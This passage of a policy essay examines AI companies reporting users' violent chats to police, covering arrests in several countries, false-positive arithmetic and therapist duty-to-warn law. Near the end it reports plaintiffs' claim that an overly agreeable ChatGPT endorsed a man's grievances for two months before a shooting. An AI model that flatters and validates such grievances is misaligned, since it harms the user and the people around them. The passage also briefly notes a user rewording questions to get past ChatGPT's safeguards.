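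Users can appeal a ban, but the company does not mention telling people that it has reported them or letting them contest a report. A person may therefore first learn of the report when police officers arrive.

Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* reports that Anthropic's data-sharing policy lets it give user information to the authorities without the usual legal order in an emergency involving an imminent risk of death or physical harm. In practice, its procedure resembles OpenAI's. In a Florida case, monitoring software flagged a user's chats, an employee read them, and the company decided the threat was credible and informed the local police.

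### Two hundred referrals and no outcomes

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company did not disclose which countries received them, how many led to an arrest or a charge, how many users they concerned, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories, one about a man in Brazil whom prosecutors have not charged.

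OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo points out that it has not committed to any particular figures. Its *Trust & transparency* page records 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026, and 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation. Even allowing for the different periods, OpenAI now seems to contact the police about violence far more often than governments make emergency requests for its user data.

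Police usually follow up on these reports, as they do with the Border Patrol's tips about drivers, so OpenAI could ask the agencies it contacts what they found. Some would refuse or forget to reply, and finding nothing at someone's house does not prove that the person was harmless, but even partial answers would be more informative than the number 200.

### Five users and a knock at the door

The Brazilian, a 36-year-old farmer, wrote to ChatGPT for nearly two months about killing his eight-year-old son, attacking other people and then dying himself. He wrote that he had offered someone 50,000 to kill him and the boy, and that the person had refused because the victim was a child. Investigators say he also asked about poisons, including ricin, and reworded his questions to get round ChatGPT's safeguards. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities.

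Police in the state of Espírito Santo arrested the man on 19 June because they believed he meant to kill his son before the 20th. According to BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026), they found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope. He spent 54 days in custody before delays in the investigation led to his release on 13 August. He wears an electronic tag and may not contact his son or the boy's mother. He denies that he intended to hurt the child, and the investigation is still open.

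The head of the state's cybercrime unit said that the search had corroborated everything OpenAI provided. The published facts don't support a claim that strong. Officers thought the rope might point to suicide, and forensic tests on the seized items were still under way. Officers were also examining his phone for any sign that he had really approached a hired killer. Rijo reports that his lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a great deal, because they might show whether ChatGPT had encouraged him or whether they were both writing a story.

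Police in Florida arrested a woman who had allegedly told Claude about a plan to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, a serious felony there. The sheriff said she had admitted using Claude like a "diary", according to the local broadcaster WINK News, cited in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). She apparently did not know that Anthropic employees could read what she wrote.

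The South Korean case began with a man in his forties who disliked Claude's answers. On 24 November he wrote that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives by freight. Anthropic told the FBI, which told the South Korean police, who traced him through his internet address. On 2 December officers went to his flat in Namyangju, near Seoul, with a tactical unit on standby. He said he had been angry and had sworn at the AI as a joke, according to Kim's *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (2026). New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that police told the news agency AFP they had found no hazardous materials and closed the case. Radar Digital, citing The Korea Herald, reports that the authorities were still considering whether the messages were a crime.

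The visit came eight days after the message, although Kim writes that Anthropic had passed the message on immediately. A man who really had explosives would have had ample time to mail them. Reports sent through the FBI to a foreign police force are poorly suited to imminent dangers.

A 41-year-old man in Katzrin, northern Israel, asked a chatbot how to deprive his wife of her freedom without bloodshed, and said he would otherwise use a gun. He then asked it to delete the conversation. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli man indicted after asking AI chatbot how to kill wife* reports that police seized his licensed firearm, and that his wife testified he had directly threatened to murder her. Prosecutors charged him on 29 November with two counts of making threats, and Maariv's *ביקש מהבינה המלאכותית לבחור כיצד יפגע באשתו* gives the same account of the charges.

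Two reports of what appears to be the same arrest differ on which company was involved. *Is Steven Spielberg's 'Minority Report' Becoming Reality?* (Khan, 2026) names Claude, but Walla's earlier *שיתף את ChatGPT בכוונתו לרצוח את אשתו* names ChatGPT. Police have not explained how they learned of the conversation.

On 3 April 2026 a French police tactical unit arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. *fbi flag of chatgpt threat leads to raid arrest in strasbourg*, from the news aggregator Particle News, reports that the FBI had alerted the French authorities, but it is unclear whether OpenAI had alerted the FBI. Police found no weapon. Prosecutors dropped the case because the man had only put questions to an AI, but he had a history of psychiatric problems and was then hospitalised against his will.

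### Threats and predictions

Some of these people may already have committed a crime. The law punishes threats, whether or not anyone carries them out, because they frighten people and make them change their lives. If the man in Katzrin told his wife that he would murder her, he committed an offence that day. In that case, the chat led police to a past crime with his wife as a witness, and the court can convict him without predicting whether he would have killed her.

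In another Florida case that ended in court, a former financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, and OpenAI reported him. According to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*, he received eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring. The sentence means that he broke the law, but it does not establish that he would have killed her.

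The South Korean man addressed his threat to Anthropic itself. A company that receives a bomb threat by post will call the police without first calculating how strongly the letter predicts an attack, and Anthropic did much the same. Its decision to report him is therefore weak evidence of how it treats users who write about hurting somebody else.

A private diary entry is harder to call a threat. Florida's law covers written threats that another person could see. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court also required prosecutors to show that a speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would find the words threatening. A woman who believed that nobody would read her messages did not disregard that risk, and her messages reached a human reader only because Anthropic was looking for threats. Prosecutors may have evidence that she knew someone might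 read them, or may argue that the terms of service had warned her.

The farmer's case is the closest to pre-crime. Brazilian law normally treats an offence as committed only once the person begins to carry it out, and police do not yet know whether he went beyond preparation. His lawyer said that if talking nonsense to an AI were a crime, everyone would go to prison. The farmer may be a false positive, or the police may have saved his life and his son's. Neither the lack of a charge nor OpenAI's use of the case as evidence of success shows which is true. Among the cases reported in newspapers, the man in Namyangju looks most like a false positive, because police examined him and his home and concluded that he posed no danger.

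The reports are closer to Greene's example of John, whose friends tell detectives about his plan to murder his former wife, than to *Minority Report*, Khan's comparison. They rely on what users disclose, so they don't require precogs. A message about a planned killing would also count as individualised evidence on Thomson's account, if a real intention to kill prompted it.

However, people can also write the same message out of anger, as a joke, as fiction, or because of unwanted thoughts. The message is weaker evidence of violence if many harmless people write such things, and a service with hundreds of millions of users could have many of them.

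### A billion users

Suppose a company's chatbot has a billion users, and one in a million of them will commit serious violence in the next year unless someone intervenes. Suppose also that the company's software detects 99% of these people and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, which would be an extraordinarily good test.

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
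| Flagged | 990 | about 1,000,000 |

About one flag in a thousand is correct, even though the software's likelihood ratio is 990, far above the 2 to 6 that Pollanen gives for court scores. Human reviewers then have to find the 990 correct flags among the million.

The next table assumes that reviewers report 900 of the 990 dangerous people. The last column gives the likelihood ratio that their review must provide in addition to the software's.

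| Share of referrals that are right | Harmless people reported | Ratio that review must add |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,100 | about 110 |
| 25% | 2,700 | about 340 |
| 50% | 900 | about 1,000 |
| 90% | 100 | about 9,000 |

For half of their referrals to be right, reviewers must dismiss more than 999 of every 1,000 harmless people they review while still referring ten of every eleven dangerous ones. If they were only six times as likely to refer a dangerous person as a harmless one, about one referral in 170 would be right.

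Reviewers can do better than a court score because they read a person's own words. Many flags will come from novelists, students or people asking about the news, and reviewers can dismiss those in seconds. The remaining flags are harder to judge. Reviewers read the same text as the software, so they may also misread a joke that the software misread. The ratio in the table therefore has to come from something the software did not already use, which might be earlier conversations or a second, more careful reading.

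The result depends on the base rate, which nobody knows. If one user in 100,000 were dangerous, review would need to add a ratio of only about 100. The false alarm rate may also be too low, because it covers all of a person's conversations over a year. If each user had 200 conversations a year and the software wrongly flagged one conversation in a thousand, with independent errors, it would flag about 18% of harmless users, or 180 million people. To keep the yearly rate at 0.1%, it could wrongly flag only about one conversation in 200,000.

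OpenAI's 200 referrals a quarter would be about 800 a year. That total alone doesn't show whether the company's filter finds most of the dangerous users or almost none of them.

The action threshold for a referral also depends on what the police do with it. Suppose that preventing a killing justifies 1,000 needless police visits, and that a visit prevents one planned killing in ten. A visit is then justified when the probability of a killing is about 1%, and review needs to raise the odds only about tenfold. If two months in jail would certainly prevent the killing but harm an innocent person a hundred times as much as a visit, detention would require a probability of about 9%, and review would need to raise the odds about a hundredfold.

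But the police and courts, not the company, decide whether a reported person is visited or jailed. OpenAI sent the farmer's messages to the FBI, and a Brazilian police force and the Brazilian courts determined what happened next. The same report might lead to a doorstep conversation in one country and a raid in another. A cautious company would set its threshold for reporting as if the police will respond harshly, unless it knew which force would receive the report and how that force behaves.

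### The therapist's duty

British Columbia relies on a case about a psychologist. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request, but they thought he was rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later he killed her.

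In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people threatened by their patients. The duty arises when a therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone. It may require the therapist to warn the potential victim, tell the police or take other steps. The court held that patient confidentiality gives way when disclosure is necessary to avert danger to others.

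Justice Stanley Mosk agreed that a therapist who had actually predicted violence should give a warning. But he objected to holding therapists liable for violence they should have predicted, because he doubted that the profession had reliable standards for predicting it. Justice William Clark dissented. He thought patients would stop confiding in therapists, people who needed treatment would avoid it, and therapists, to protect themselves from lawsuits, would have more people committed.

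The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases have a good argument if Mosk's narrower rule applies. They say that OpenAI's own reviewers recognised the danger. If they did, a court could hold that a company must tell someone when its staff conclude that a person is dangerous, without having to decide what a competent reader of a billion people's chats should notice.

Such a rule would give companies a reason not to read their users' chats. A company that never reads them would never reach the conclusion that creates the duty, so a careful company would face more liability than a careless one. Courts could reduce the problem by also requiring reasonable monitoring, but that would bring back the standard Mosk objected to and the million false alarms.

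A therapist has met the patient, can ask what he meant, and can go on treating him. A reviewer at OpenAI, by contrast, reads a stranger's messages and cannot ask him anything without revealing that the company is watching. However, the reviewer has an exact record of the conversation, which few therapists have.

The facts of *Tarasoff* don't fit the province's claim well. The therapist did call the police, but the woman was killed anyway, and her family complained that nobody had warned her. California courts and legislators later narrowed the duty. Under a 1985 statute, therapists could be liable for failing to warn only if a patient had made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. OpenAI's criteria go further than that statute requires of therapists, because they allow the company to report a user who has named no victim. If the court sees the chats, it will presumably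 become clear whether the Tumbler Ridge attacker named anyone or even mentioned a school.

### Should companies report more people?

One argument for a lower threshold is that the police can find out more about a user than the company can. A company cannot see that his neighbours have complained about him or that he bought a rifle last month. An officer may be able to check both without leaving the station, and the results could raise the likelihood ratio well above what the chat alone provides. In Katzrin, the wife's testimony made the case much stronger than any message could. On this view, companies should refer a user well before they are convinced that he is a threat, because they are asking someone better informed to look.

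A fixed, lower threshold would also give executives less discretion. The plaintiffs allege that in June 2025 people concerned with OpenAI's public image overruled people who had read the chats. Even if that is false, a company that decides each case in private will always face that suspicion.

But the gain from reporting more people may be small. In the table above, reviewers already report 900 of the 990 dangerous people whom the software finds, so a lower threshold could add at most 90. If companies accepted referrals that are right one time in ten instead of one in two, they would report 7,200 more harmless people. The police would have less time for each report and might miss a real plot among the jokes. A lower threshold would do much more good if reviewers are currently finding only a third of the dangerous users, but nobody outside the companies can tell what share they find.

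Companies also have a reason to report too many people, just as doctors and judges have a reason to detain too many. In all 38 Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, the plaintiffs blame OpenAI for not reporting someone. Even a minor arrest can reduce the number of callbacks a job applicant gets, but a harmless user who loses a job after an arrest is less likely to reach court or the newspapers. A company that considers only its own liability will therefore report any conversation it might later be blamed for not reporting.

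As Clark feared, users may say less if they learn that a stranger may read their conversations and call the police. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and some of them are suicidal or frightened by their own thoughts. If they hide those thoughts, they get no referral to a crisis service, and the company loses its chance to notice them. Someone planning an attack can switch to another chatbot or run one on their own computer, where no company is watching, so the users a company can still monitor will increasingly be people who are harmless or careless.

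There is some evidence on this from therapy. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they adopted laws on therapists' duties, and estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have confided less, or therapists may have turned away the most worrying ones. I would not rely much on the figure, because therapy patients commit only a small share of all killings, so such a large effect on the total is surprising, and other changes in those states could explain part of it. But the study does show that we can't assume a duty to warn saves lives.

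The argument from candour also works only if talking to the chatbot does people good. The Tumbler Ridge families claim that an overly agreeable version of ChatGPT contributed to the shooting. If a chatbot endorses a man's grievances for two months, he might be better off telling it less. Confiding in ChatGPT is valuable mainly when it leads him to a person who can help.

Companies should tell users plainly, on the screen where they type, that staff may read violent messages and report them. Unlike a sentence deep in the terms of service, this would meet Jorgensen's requirement that people can foresee and avoid what will count against them. The woman in Florida, for example, might have used a paper diary instead if she had seen such a warning. Some users would be less candid, but those who confide in a chatbot because they wrongly believe it is private have not agreed to the risk of being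 reported.
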